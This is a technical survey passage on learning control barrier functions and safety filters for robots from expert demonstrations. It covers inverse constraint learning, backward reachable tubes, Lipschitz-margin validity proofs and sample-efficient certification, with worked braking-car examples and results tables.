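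Even with a good threshold, an unlikely control may be safe. For the driver who always brakes at 3 m/s², full braking is unlikely. If the car starts at 3 m/s, 1.6 meters from the wall, 0.1 seconds of full braking brings it to 2.5 m/s and 1.325 meters from the wall. Continued full braking would stop it 0.70 meters short of the wall, but the state becomes a negative sample. From the driver's own next state, which counts as safe, full braking would stop the car only 0.59 meters short.

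The method should work best when the demonstrations include nearly everything that is safe. In one of Castañeda and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot moved at random through a room, and they kept only the runs in which it neither hit the obstacle nor left the room. In such data, a control is rare mainly in states where it tends to cause a collision or an exit. Most experts have a goal, though, and leave out many safe controls that don't serve it.

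### When a negative sample lands on a safe trajectory

For example, a robot that sets its own velocity might drive due east at 1 m/s in two demonstrations, along parallel lines 10 centimeters apart. Because it always heads east, the behavior-cloning model assigns a low probability to north. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, one step north from the southern line covers 10 centimeters and ends on the northern line. If the northern demonstration recorded a state there, that state is now both a safe sample and a negative one.

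If both labels have equal weight and the same margin m, their combined loss at this state is

[m − h]₊ + [h + m]₊ = 2m for every h between −m and m.

Training then favors neither a positive nor a negative value. If this happens throughout the data, a small positive constant does as well as any other function on these two terms, and it also satisfies the derivative condition. This may explain the barriers with a single value. If the negative samples have more weight at such a state, h falls below zero on a path the expert drove safely.

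If the two lines were a meter apart, the negative samples would land between them and would not contradict any demonstration. More demonstrations can therefore make the labels worse. Denser data help the layer method, however, because they allow smaller balls.

Tabbara and Sibai blame such overlaps for the poor results of in-distribution barriers in their two-dimensional navigation task, where the trajectories were close together. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* finds the same problem in the pendulum data but expects it to occur less in high dimensions. One fix is to discard negative samples that land too close to a demonstrated state, but this again requires a way to measure distance between states.

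### Unfamiliar states and dangerous states

There is good reason to treat undemonstrated states as off limits. Castañeda and colleagues want to keep the machine in familiar states because learned controllers can behave unpredictably elsewhere. For that purpose, labeling an unfamiliar state negative is correct even if the state is harmless. Robey and colleagues likewise need to limit the certified set to the region their evidence covers.

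Because h is a single number, a negative value can mean either that no demonstrator visited a state or that the state is a crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the only way to avoid them is to swerve onto an empty shoulder that no demonstrator used. The collision and the shoulder are both labeled negative, so nothing in training makes h higher on the shoulder. A designer who knows the failure set should therefore give actual failures a larger margin than generated samples, so that h is lower at the failures.

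The more common problem is excessive caution. Tayal and colleagues argue that relying on a behavior-cloning model makes the certified set too small when the demonstrations don't cover the whole safe set. Tabbara and Sibai use a gentler penalty, which lowers h at simulated next states without requiring it to be negative. Yu and colleagues, who have some labeled failures, count an unlabeled state as unsafe unless their model finds a control that leads from it to a familiar safe state.

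*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* still makes this assumption. It treats all of the expert's states as safe and all of the learner's as unsafe, and calls this a simplification. The assumption becomes less accurate as training succeeds, because a learner that imitates the expert well visits the same states, which then receive both labels.

How much we can infer from a state's absence from the demonstrations depends on where the experts were trying to go. An area is probably dangerous if the shortest route to the goal crosses it and every expert drives around it. If no expert had a reason to go there, its absence from the data is no evidence of danger.

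## Inferring which states are unsafe from expert choices and partly labeled logs

Inverse constraint learning uses knowledge of the expert's goal to infer which unvisited states are probably unsafe. The goal can be specified by a reward function that scores task performance or by a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) looks for a constraint that forbids high-reward behavior the expert could have chosen but didn't.

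In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove that if an expert's trajectory has the highest total reward of all those that satisfy the constraint, any alternative with a higher total reward must violate the constraint somewhere. The proof doesn't show which states on the alternative are unsafe. If every expert crosses a room by going around the middle, the unsafe part of the straight line could be half a meter long or nearly all of it. Experts who cross between other pairs of doors narrow this down, because any state they pass through is safe.

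Knowing the goal also prevents some of the errors that Castañeda and colleagues' method makes when labeling the outcomes of unlikely controls. For example, harder braking would only have delayed the driver who always brakes at 3 m/s², so never braking harder isn't evidence of a constraint.

### From a reference controller to a barrier

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai use this idea to label training data for a barrier. They train the barrier h together with a constraint function ĉ, whose high values mean "unsafe". Both functions start at zero, and each round has four steps:

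1. Simulate the reference controller from random starting states. Label the states it visits unsafe if ĉ is at least a threshold δ, and safe otherwise.
2. Train h on these labels with the usual hinge loss.
3. Simulate the reference controller again, this time corrected by a safety filter built on h.
4. Retrain ĉ toward 1 on the states that the filtered runs visit and toward −1 on the states that the experts visited.

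In the first round every label is "safe", so the filter doesn't keep the robot away from the obstacle. The filtered runs go through the obstacle where the experts' runs don't, so ĉ rises there. In the next round h excludes those states. Ideally, the rounds continue until the filtered runs look like the experts' runs.

Step 4 minimizes a squared error, so if the filtered runs visit a state s times and the experts visit it e times, the best value of ĉ at that state is (s − e)/(s + e). With the threshold δ = 0.6, which Yang and Sibai used for two of their four systems, a state counts as unsafe when the filtered runs visit it at least four times as often as the experts. The results are highly sensitive to δ, and Yang and Sibai suggest choosing it by a grid search on validation data. If that search compares collision rates, someone must be able to recognize a collision, even without a formula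 for one.

Training a barrier in every round is slow, so the main experiments train one only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the simulated controller tries a grid of controls, rules out those that lead to a state labeled unsafe one time step later, and picks the remaining control closest to the reference command. This reduced training time by 62% on the simplest system and by 20% on the most complicated one.

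The first test system is a robot that must get past a round obstacle and whose velocity is controlled directly. The second is an inverted pendulum that must stay within limits on its angle and angular velocity. The third is a Dubins car, which moves at a fixed speed and is controlled only by steering, and the fourth is a quadrotor with a six-dimensional state that must not hit the ground. The table compares the filters with those from Lindemann and colleagues' method, which relabels points at the edge of the data, and with barriers trained on correct labels. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or another failure, then the percentage that reached the goal.

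| System | Edge relabeling | Inverse constraint learning | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-controlled robot | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Dubins car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The in-distribution method did slightly better than edge relabeling on the pendulum and also failed on the quadrotor, with collisions in 66% of runs. Inverse constraint learning is clearly better than both, but its 17% collision rate is still high. Correct labels reduce the rate to 1.5%, so most of the remaining collisions seem to come from wrong labels. The shortcut is partly responsible, since without it 9.3% of the quadrotor's runs ended in a collision.

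Once ĉ is available, the grid search could also run on the robot in place of a barrier. Yang and Sibai tried this, and the quadrotor crashed in 32% of runs with the grid used in training. With nine times as many grid cells, it crashed in 24%, and the search took about seven times as long as the barrier's quadratic program.

The "experts" in the tests were the same reference controllers given to the learner, corrected by filters built on barriers that Yang and Sibai had designed or trained beforehand. This favors the method because these experts deviated from the reference only when a barrier required it, which human experts can't be expected to do.

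### Why the inferred set is larger than the failure set

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that under ideal conditions inverse constraint learning infers the backward reachable tube of the failure set, which contains all states from which failure is unavoidable. For the braking car, the inferred set is d < v²/10, not just the collision states d < 0, even though the driver's only concern is the wall. This is exactly the set that the best barrier excludes.

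They first note that a driver who avoids hitting the wall must also avoid every state from which hitting it is unavoidable. Forbidding those states as well does not change the best way to drive, so we cannot tell from recordings of safe driving whether the constraint forbids only hitting the wall or those states too.

The theorem covers one round of inverse constraint learning. The learner maximizes the reward plus a bonus for randomness, with no constraint, so it visits every state with nonzero probability. The expert maximizes the same objective but avoids failure, so it never enters the tube but visits every state outside it with nonzero probability. The best classifier between the two is the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visiting frequency to the expert's. That ratio is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else.

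This proof assumes that the reward is known, that the optimization is exact, and that the expert's behavior is random enough to cover all the safe states. The result depends almost entirely on the last assumption. If experts visit every safe state, then the unvisited states are exactly the unsafe ones, and we could find the tube just by listing them. The theorem doesn't apply when coverage is incomplete, which is exactly when knowledge of the task is useful.

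Kim and colleagues explain that if the learner visits all reachable states, the learned constraint can then forbid everything the expert didn't do, whether or not it was dangerous. They therefore combine demonstrations of many tasks that share one constraint, since a state avoided in one task may turn out to be safe in another. Their condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies, each limited by the constraint, as there are pairs of state and control, which comes to 400 for a grid world with 100 cells and four moves. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems, and instead guarantee that a policy trained under the learned constraint earns at least the expert's reward and is nearly as safe.

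Qadri and colleagues checked their result on a simulated car with a round obstacle and wind-like disturbances. Experts drove about 200 combinations of start and goal. The inferred sets resembled the tubes that a Hamilton–Jacobi solver computed on a grid of 8 million points. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to limited coverage. When the car had strong controls, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. This may be why the method appeared to recover the failure set in earlier work, which mostly used agile systems.

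The difference between the failure set and the set of states from which failure is unavoidable can matter even when it is small. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) measures this difference for a vehicle at racing speed by simulating a library of backup maneuvers from each state. Of the states that do not overlap an obstacle, 2.6% had no maneuver that ended safely. This method needs a known failure set, and it overestimates the share of unsafe states if the library is small, giving 6.5% with only one maneuver.

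Because the tube depends on the dynamics, a learned constraint may be wrong for another machine. If the demonstrations come from a car that can brake at only 3 m/s², the inferred set is d < v²/6, and a car with better brakes that obeys this constraint will slow down earlier than it needs to. Transferring the constraint to a machine with weaker brakes is more dangerous for a safety filter. At 10 m/s, the set inferred from a car that brakes at 5 m/s² allows a distance of 10 meters, but a truck that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 16.7 meters. Qadri and colleagues analyze this case for policies trained from scratch on the new machine. Those policies can learn to slow down sooner, but a filter that reused the old certified set would require harder braking than the truck is capable of. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states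 that every inferred set contains, which should approximate the failure set.

Zhang and colleagues try to learn the constraint itself, without known dynamics. They fit a dynamics model to the expert's transitions, add random noise to short stretches of the expert's controls, and simulate the results. If a simulated stretch has a higher total reward than the expert's own controls, including an estimate of later rewards, training raises the average constraint value along it. In the exact version of their rule, a stretch that ends where failure is unavoidable has a value of minus infinity, so it never counts as better than the expert's. The evidence therefore comes from shortcuts that enter and then leave forbidden states.

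In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions (the area they share divided by their combined area) averaged 0.71. An earlier method reached 0.43, although it also had data that could include violations. A planner using the inferred maps still broke the true constraint in 4% to 9% of time steps, compared with 0% to 6% for the same planner with the true map. The method requires a known reward, and its simulations become less reliable away from the demonstrations. Turning its output into a barrier would still require finding the states from which a violation can't be avoided.

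### Experts who avoid states for other reasons

A driver may brake at no more than 3 m/s² because passengers dislike anything harder. Braking later and harder would have saved time, so an algorithm given only the driver's goal of arriving quickly will infer that states with d < v²/6 are forbidden, and its safety constraint will include the comfort preference. Yang and Sibai acknowledge this problem, noting that the inferred unsafe set becomes too large if the expert departs from the reference controller at states that are actually safe.

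The method usually errs by being too cautious, but it can also be too lenient. It treats everything the expert does as permitted, so if an expert accepts a risk to save time, the method learns that the risky states are safe.

Comparing several experts can help separate preferences from safety constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups demonstrations by the preferences they seem to reflect, learns separate reward weights for each group, and infers one set of constraints that all the experts share. Gentle braking can count as a preference if only some drivers do it, but if all of them do, the recordings provide no way to tell whether the reason is comfort or safety.

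The evidence is much stronger when both the nominal command and the corrected one are visible. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, study robots that infer obstacles from one another's corrections. When a robot that can accelerate in any direction uses a barrier to avoid a round obstacle of known radius, the difference between its two commands points directly away from the obstacle's center. Because the filter makes the smallest possible change, the corrected command meets the barrier condition with equality, which determines the distance to the obstacle. One correction is therefore enough to locate the obstacle, but the method can't locate it if the filter doesn't intervene.

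Even in this favorable setting, corrections can have other causes. When the robots must also keep a formation, a robot may swerve because of a teammate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ignore very small corrections and those that the formation rule alone can explain. They can do this because they know the rule, but we rarely know all the other reasons a human expert might take a detour.

### Filling in the labels before a crash

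Logs that include crashes provide direct evidence of danger, but the evidence is clear only at the moment of impact. Yu and colleagues leave the nine steps before each collision unlabeled, then label them during training.

With a true barrier h, an unlabeled state is safe if some control leads from it to a state with h > 0. But a partly trained barrier may be wrong about that next state, especially if the state is unlike anything in the labeled data. Yu and colleagues therefore require the next state both to have h > 0 and to resemble the labeled data.

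The method screens out unfamiliar states with a rejection model, a network with two outputs trained on the labeled states. Training pushes the first output above 0.1 on safe states and below 0.1 on unsafe ones, and does the same for the second output with a threshold of 0.9. A next state passes if both outputs are above their thresholds, so the test accepts only states that look clearly safe. If both outputs are 0.5, for example, the first indicates "safe" and the second "unsafe", and the model rejects the state. However, the training loss doesn't involve unfamiliar states, so the method relies on the network giving them intermediate scores, and neural networks can be confidently wrong far from their training data.

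Trying every control at every unlabeled state would be slow, so Yu and colleagues train another network, the actor, to choose the control that leads to the highest value of h at a familiar next state. If this control doesn't lead to a familiar state with h > 0, they label the original state unsafe, assuming no other control would do better. A poorly trained actor can therefore make safe states look unsafe. The actor also supplies the control for the derivative term in the barrier's loss, which avoids the problem with gentle demonstrations.

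The car example shows how the labels depend on the log. At 10 m/s and 12 meters from the wall, 0.2 seconds of full braking brings the car to 9 m/s at 10.1 meters, where it can still stop with 2 meters to spare. If the log contains safe runs with hard braking, this next state resembles logged states, and the original state is labeled "safe". If every driver in the safe runs brakes at 3 m/s², they are all at least 13.5 meters away when their speed is 9 m/s. The rejection model may then reject the next state, in which case the original state is labeled "unsafe". At 10 m/s and 8 meters from the wall, the car can't stop in time, and a correct barrier leads to the label "unsafe" whichever drivers are in the log.

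Labeling starts only after the first tenth of training, when the barrier has become somewhat reliable. The algorithm also recomputes a state's label each time it samples that state, so a better barrier can correct an early mistake.

Yu and colleagues ran into another problem, in which h shrank toward zero everywhere while still violating the conditions. Their hinge loss has no margins, so with a linear rate function, halving h halves every violation without fixing any of them, and h = 0 gives a loss of zero. They prevent this by dividing h by its average over a fixed sample of safe states. Rescaling h then doesn't change the loss, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the shape of h. Positive margins, as in Robey and colleagues' loss, also rule out the zero function.

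The simulations used three vehicle models with static obstacles and data from controllers that steer away from obstacles as if repelled by them. A standard neural barrier did worse when the controllers' settings were randomized, as we would expect if h has to accommodate every recorded control. Dividing by the average kept training from diverging on two of the models, a Dubins car and a bicycle model. The third, whose control sets its acceleration, had simpler dynamics and trained successfully either way. Removing the rejection model noticeably slowed learning. Even a small amount of unlabeled data sped up learning, probably because the moments before a crash lie near the boundary of the safe set, while cautious successful runs stay away from it.

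The real-world test used a wheeled robot among pedestrians. Someone drove it by hand for 40 minutes, and 25 of those minutes consisted of deliberate failures. Each method then had 30 runs:

| Method | Success rate | Closest distance to obstacles in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' barrier | 93.3% | 0.58 m |
| Standard neural barrier | 46.7% | 0.61 m |
| Repulsion-based controller | 80.0% | 0.67 m |
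| Standard navigation software, older version | 80.0% | 0.70 m |
| Standard navigation software, newer version | 86.7% | 0.68 m |

The improvement over the standard neural barrier is large, with 28 successes against 14. The lead over the newer navigation software is only two runs, which could easily be chance. It is also hard to tell how much of the success is due to the barrier, because the controller still uses the rejection model at run time. The controller samples many controls rather than solving a quadratic program, discards those that lead to a negative or unfamiliar state, and picks the remaining one that best serves the goal.

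All of the method's failures involved pedestrians who moved in ways the data didn't contain. This is a serious limitation for a robot with a top speed of 0.22 m/s, which is too slow to get out of a walking person's way at the last moment. Training also takes the pedestrians' next positions from the log, and this assumes they would have walked the same way whatever the robot did.

### Demonstrations without recorded controls

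Yang and Sibai's algorithm uses only the states in the expert's demonstrations, but it needs a dynamics model and a reference controller to generate the runs it compares with those demonstrations. In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues also learn from states alone, but they get the comparison runs from a policy that is learning to imitate the expert.

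They replace the derivative condition with a version for two successive states, s and s′:

q(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)).

If q is non-negative, h has not fallen faster than allowed. Computing q requires neither the control input nor a dynamics model, since the next state already reflects both. Training raises q on the expert's transitions and lowers it on the learner's. A hinge loss pushes h above zero on the expert's states and below zero on the learner's, and another penalty keeps q from becoming too steep. The learner gets a reward for transitions with high q.

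Comparing the expert with an imitator gives weaker evidence of danger than comparing the expert with a reference controller. A reference controller goes where the task leads, so the expert has a reason for avoiding the states it visits. An imitator can also reach states the expert doesn't visit merely because it hasn't yet learned to imitate well. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the barrier may suppress safe behavior if the experts show only a few of the possible strategies.

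The safety results are nevertheless good. In a simulated maze with a wall that was absent during training, an imitation method that trains a policy network collided in 20.5% of runs, and one that plans ahead collided in 12.3%. With the barrier, neither collided, although the planner's average reward fell from 0.46 to 0.34. The methods were also trained in simulation and run on a small race car, with 20 trials each. Without the barrier, the policy network had 10 collisions and the planner had 6, and neither ever reached the goal. With the barrier, neither collided, and the planner reached the goal 13 times. The policy network reached it only once, so its lack of collisions is weak evidence that it drives safely. Even for the planner, 20 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

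Whether the barrier can handle new walls depends on its inputs. In the obstacle tests, these were the car's position and whether an obstacle occupied the map cell directly beneath it. During training the learner ran into walls in many places, while the expert never did, so an occupied cell was a reliable sign of danger wherever it appeared. The inputs did not include speed, so a barrier of this kind can't represent a stopping distance. For the braking car, it would have to give the same output at 1 m/s as at 10 m/s.

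## Lipschitz and margin conditions that extend a barrier from samples to all nearby states

Training enforces the barrier conditions at finitely many samples, but the safety filter relies on them at every state the machine passes through. A bound on how fast the conditions can change from state to state extends them to states near the samples. If a condition holds at a sample with some margin, it also holds at every state close enough that the change can't exceed that margin.

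### The margin argument

Let q be a function of the state that should be non-negative, and suppose that q(xᵢ) ≥ m at a sample xᵢ, for some margin m > 0. Suppose also that q has Lipschitz constant L near the sample, so that |q(x) − q(xᵢ)| ≤ L‖x − xᵢ‖. Then for every state x within distance ε of xᵢ,

q(x) = q(xᵢ) + (q(x) − q(xᵢ)) ≥ m − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ m − Lε.

The right side is non-negative if ε ≤ m/L. A condition that holds with margin m at a sample therefore holds everywhere within m/L of it. The samples form an ε-net of a region if every point of the region lies within ε of some sample. In that case, the condition holds throughout the region if ε ≤ m/L at every sample.

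The braking car's barrier h = d − v²/10 equals 1 at the sample d = 11, v = 10. The gradient of h has components 1 and −v/5, so its length is at most 2.42 for speeds up to 11 m/s. Therefore, h ≥ 0 at every state within 1/2.42, or about 0.41, of this sample, if one meter and one meter per second count as equal distances.

### The validity theorem

Robey and colleagues use this argument three times. D is the union of balls of radius ε around the demonstrated states, and a thin layer of negative samples surrounds it.

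The first use of the Lipschitz bound is to show that h is negative throughout the layer. This holds if h ≤ −m_unsafe at every negative sample and the negative samples form a net of the layer with spacing ε_neg < m_unsafe/L_h. A system that keeps h non-negative then can't cross the layer to leave D.

The second use is at the safe samples. If h ≥ m_safe at a safe sample and ε ≤ m_safe/L_h there, then h ≥ 0 on the whole ball of radius ε around it. This guarantees a minimum size for the certified set.

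For the derivative condition, Robey and colleagues hold the control fixed at the expert's choice uᵢ and apply the argument to

q(x) = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)uᵢ) + α(h(x)).

If q(xᵢ) ≥ m_dyn and ε ≤ m_dyn/L_q, then uᵢ satisfies the derivative condition at every state within ε of xᵢ. The ε-balls around the xᵢ cover D, so every state in D has at least one control that satisfies the condition, which is all the definition of a barrier requires.

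Together these steps give the validity theorem. It assumes that

- the dynamics are control-affine and known exactly, with f and g locally Lipschitz;
- h is twice continuously differentiable, and α is locally Lipschitz and strictly increasing with α(0) = 0;
- the demonstrated controls respect the control limits, and D contains no failures;
- h ≤ −m_unsafe at every negative sample, and these samples form a net of the layer with ε_neg < m_unsafe/L_h at each one;
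- h ≥ m_safe at a non-empty subset of the demonstrated states, with ε ≤ m_safe/L_h at each one;
- q ≥ m_dyn at every demonstrated pair, with ε ≤ m_dyn/L_q at each one.

Here L_h and L_q are local constants, valid in the ball around each sample. The certified set then lies inside D and contains the balls around the chosen safe samples. It also has a valid barrier, meaning that at every state in D, some allowed control meets the derivative condition. Any locally Lipschitz controller that always picks such a control keeps the system in the certified set forever.

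The theorem applies however h was found, so it can also be used to check a trained network. Its least realistic assumption is that the dynamics are known exactly. If the model or the state estimate has errors, the margin must be large enough to cover them too.

A barrier that passes this check never describes the largest possible control-invariant set. The derivative condition holds throughout D, including just outside the certified set, where h is slightly negative and some control can raise it. The larger set where h ≥ −c, for a small positive c, is therefore also control-invariant and free of failures. So the car's best barrier, d − v²/10, fails the check. Full braking on its boundary only holds h at zero, which leaves no margin.

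### Why the conditions conflict

If every demonstrated state has to be a safe sample, no function can meet all the conditions. A point on the boundary of D lies within ε of some demonstrated state, so the safe condition requires h to be non-negative there. But the point also belongs to the layer, where h must be negative. This argument applies to any dataset, although Robey and colleagues say only that the conditions "may be incompatible".

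They describe the conflict in terms of slope. Near the boundary, h has to fall by m_safe + m_unsafe over a distance of at most about ε + ε_neg, so its slope must be at least

(m_safe + m_unsafe)/(ε + ε_neg),

which is never below both of the slopes that the theorem allows, m_safe/ε and m_unsafe/ε_neg. Larger margins don't help, because doubling them doubles the required slope along with the allowed ones. Finer sampling fails in the same way.

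Robey and colleagues drop the safe constraint at demonstrated states too close to a negative sample. The cutoff distance is (m_safe + m_unsafe)/L_h, which leaves a buffer just wide enough for h to fall by m_safe + m_unsafe without exceeding slope L_h. This width doesn't depend on the sample spacing, so finer sampling raises the allowed slopes without raising the required one.

### The planar example

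Robey and colleagues checked the conditions in their two-dimensional example, in which the demonstrations circle the origin and the negative samples lie on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5. Dividing each margin by the sample spacing gives the largest Lipschitz constant that the theorem allows:

| Condition | Margin | Spacing | Allowed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| h at safe samples | 0.1 | 0.0167 | 6 |
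| h at negative samples | 0.3 | 0.0333 | 9 |
| Derivative condition | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.6 |

The buffer is essential here because the outermost demonstrated states, at radius 0.467, are only 0.033 from the outer circle of negative samples. A safe constraint there would require a slope of 0.4/0.033 = 12, above both limits on h. Robey and colleagues imposed the constraint only on three circles with radii from 0.267 to 0.333. These are at least 0.167 from any negative sample, so an average slope of 2.4 is enough.

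The limit of 0.6 for the derivative condition applies only where q barely reaches its margin. At a sample where q = 0.1, the allowed constant is 6. A limit of 0.6 everywhere would seem very strict, since q contains α(h) = h, which itself has to change by about 2.4 per unit of distance. Robey and colleagues therefore checked that q(xᵢ) − L_q ε is positive at each sample and did the same for the two conditions on h, and every sample passed.

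For the constants L_h and L_q, however, they used the lengths of the gradients at the samples. A gradient gives the slope at one point, and the function may be steeper elsewhere in the ball. For the car at d = 11 and v = 10, the gradient of h has length √5, which suggests that h is non-negative within 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 of the sample. The state d = 10.8, v = 10.4 is exactly that far away, but h there is 10.8 − 10.816 = −0.016, so the car would hit the wall.

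A rigorous version needs a bound H on the curvature of h, meaning how fast its gradient can change within the ball. Taylor's theorem then gives

h(x) ≥ h(xᵢ) − ‖∇h(xᵢ)‖ε − Hε²/2.

For the car, H = 0.2 and the last term is −0.02, which is enough to cover the shortfall. With the planar example's spacing of 0.0167, the last term is only about 0.00014H, so H would have to be around 720 for this term alone to use up the safe margin of 0.1. The shortcut is probably harmless for h, but less clearly so for q, because a curvature of 72 would use up the margin of 0.01 even at a sample where the gradient of q is zero.

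The sample spacing of 0.0167 also seems slightly too small. The three circles are 0.033 apart and have 80 samples each, so neighboring samples on the outer circle are 0.026 apart. A state midway between two circles and midway between neighboring samples is about 0.021 from the nearest sample in Euclidean distance. With that distance, the allowed constant for the derivative condition falls from 0.6 to 0.48. More samples would easily fix this in two dimensions, but the published check is not quite a proof.

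In simulation, the system also converged to the certified ring from starting points well outside D, where the theorem doesn't apply. Robey and colleagues suggest that the smoothness conditions help the barrier generalize, but convergence in a two-dimensional system with no control limits is weak evidence about harder systems.

### Bounding the slope of a learned function

For random Fourier features, the constants are easy to bound. The barrier is a weighted sum of ℓ cosines, and the slope of each cosine is at most the length of its frequency vector. If W is the matrix whose rows are these vectors, then

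L_h ≤ √(2/ℓ)·‖W‖·‖θ‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The designer knows W and θ after training, so computing the bound takes almost no time. With the planar example's 200 features and frequencies of standard deviation 1.2, Robey and colleagues' general formula gives L_h ≤ 2.2‖θ‖ with 99% probability over the random draw. Weights with a norm below about 2.7 would therefore guarantee a constant under 6, which is one more reason to minimize the norm. Each further derivative of a cosine adds only another factor of its frequency, so the curvature terms missing from the planar check have simple bounds too.

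Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard. Since tanh and most other common activation functions never have a slope above 1, the product of the norms of the weight matrices is a valid upper bound, but it is usually very loose. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second layer does the reverse. Each matrix has norm 2, so the product bound is 4. The true constant is at most 1, because each coordinate is doubled by one layer and halved by the other.

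LipSDP, a 2019 method, avoids much of this looseness. Between any two inputs to the network, the change in a neuron's output has the same sign as the change in its input and is no larger. LipSDP imposes these relations on all neurons together and uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, to find the smallest bound it can prove from them. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this bound as the least conservative available with polynomial-time guarantees, but notes severe problems with deep and wide networks.

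Newer variants scale better. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE gives bounds nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and that EP-LipSDP preserves the optimal bound by solving an eigenvalue problem instead. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes tighter bounds by restricting the inputs to a chosen region. These local bounds suit the validity theorem, which needs a Lipschitz constant only for the small ball around each sample.

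The derivative condition is more demanding because q contains the gradient of h. The product rule gives

L_q ≤ M·L_∇ + L_h·(L_F + L_α),

where M bounds the system's speed ‖f + guᵢ‖, L_F is the Lipschitz constant of f + guᵢ, L_α is that of α, and L_∇ is that of ∇h. The last of these is the difficult one. A network's gradient is a product of weight matrices with activation slopes in between, and moving x changes the slopes in every layer at once. If h(x) = a(b(x)), where b stands for the early layers and a for the later ones, the constant for the derivative of h is at most

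L_a′·L_b² + L_a·L_b′,

where the primes mark the constants of the derivatives. Because of the square, an overestimate of L_b by a factor of two makes the first term four times too large.

In 2020 Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound L_∇ for a network except sampling after training, which can miss the steepest point. That is no longer the situation:

- *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derived provable curvature bounds for deep networks with differentiable activations.
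- *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) builds such bounds up layer by layer. It includes a version anchored at one point, which is all the margin argument needs, since it only ever compares a state with a fixed sample.
- *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) uses Lipschitz bounds for a particular input region to bound the matrix of second derivatives there.
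- *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the first tractable bound on how fast that matrix can change. For a network, this is the missing ingredient in a rigorous check of q that starts from gradients at the samples.

Another option is to fix the Lipschitz constant before training. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does this for control Lyapunov functions, a related type of certificate that proves a system settles at a target state. The network's layers guarantee the chosen constant whatever the weights are. The condition on the certificate's rate of change still needs a separate bound, and the method checks this condition by repeatedly subdividing the state space.

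### How many samples the proof needs

The planar example fits in a square about one unit wide, so a spacing of 1/60 takes 60 samples per axis, or 3,600 in total. The aircraft problem has six dimensions, and the same spacing there takes 60⁶ samples, or about 47 billion. Each of the 400 simulated aircraft demonstrations would then have to contain about 117 million well-spread states.

These counts are rough, because the corners of a grid cell are farther from its center than its faces are. In n dimensions, a grid with step 2ε/√n is fine enough, which lowers the planar count to 1,849 but raises the six-dimensional count to about 164 billion.

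Loose Lipschitz bounds require many more samples for the same reason. Doubling the bound halves the allowed spacing, which multiplies the number of samples by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. The product bound in the two-layer example above is four times too large, so in six dimensions it would require 4,096 times as many samples.

Using demonstrations to keep the region small, as Robey and colleagues hope to do, would reduce its width but not the exponent. It may help more that the samples for the derivative condition don't have to come from an expert. When the dynamics are known, a designer can place a sample anywhere and test it with the best allowed control, so the 47 billion points require computation rather than demonstrations.

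*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) reduces the number of samples by spacing them more widely where h is large. It considers discrete-time systems in which a learned controller chooses the control that moves the state from x to x⁺. The barrier condition is h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), so h may lose at most a fraction α of its value in one step. This condition contains no gradient, so the Lipschitz constant that is hardest to obtain is no longer needed.

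Their idea is to test a strict condition at the samples and prove a weaker one in between. Suppose every sample satisfies the condition with rate α and an extra margin δ, and the goal is to prove it everywhere with a larger rate β. If L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the map from x to x⁺, the allowed spacing is

ε ≤ [δ + (β − α)h] / [L_h(L_f + 1 − β)],

where h is the lowest value in the slice of the certified set that the samples cover. The term (β − α)h acts as an additional margin that grows with distance from the boundary. With α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, samples can be 11 times as far apart where h = 0.5 as at the boundary.

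In a two-dimensional example with these values of α and δ, the savings were large:

| Rate β to prove | Samples with uniform spacing | Samples with variable spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.79 million | 274,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.29 million | 140,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.06 million | 112,000 |

The checks with variable spacing took between 6 and 15 seconds. Proving a weaker rate is enough if the goal is only to stay in the set, since even β = 1 ensures h(x⁺) ≥ 0. When a sample fails, the designer can add it to the training data and retrain.

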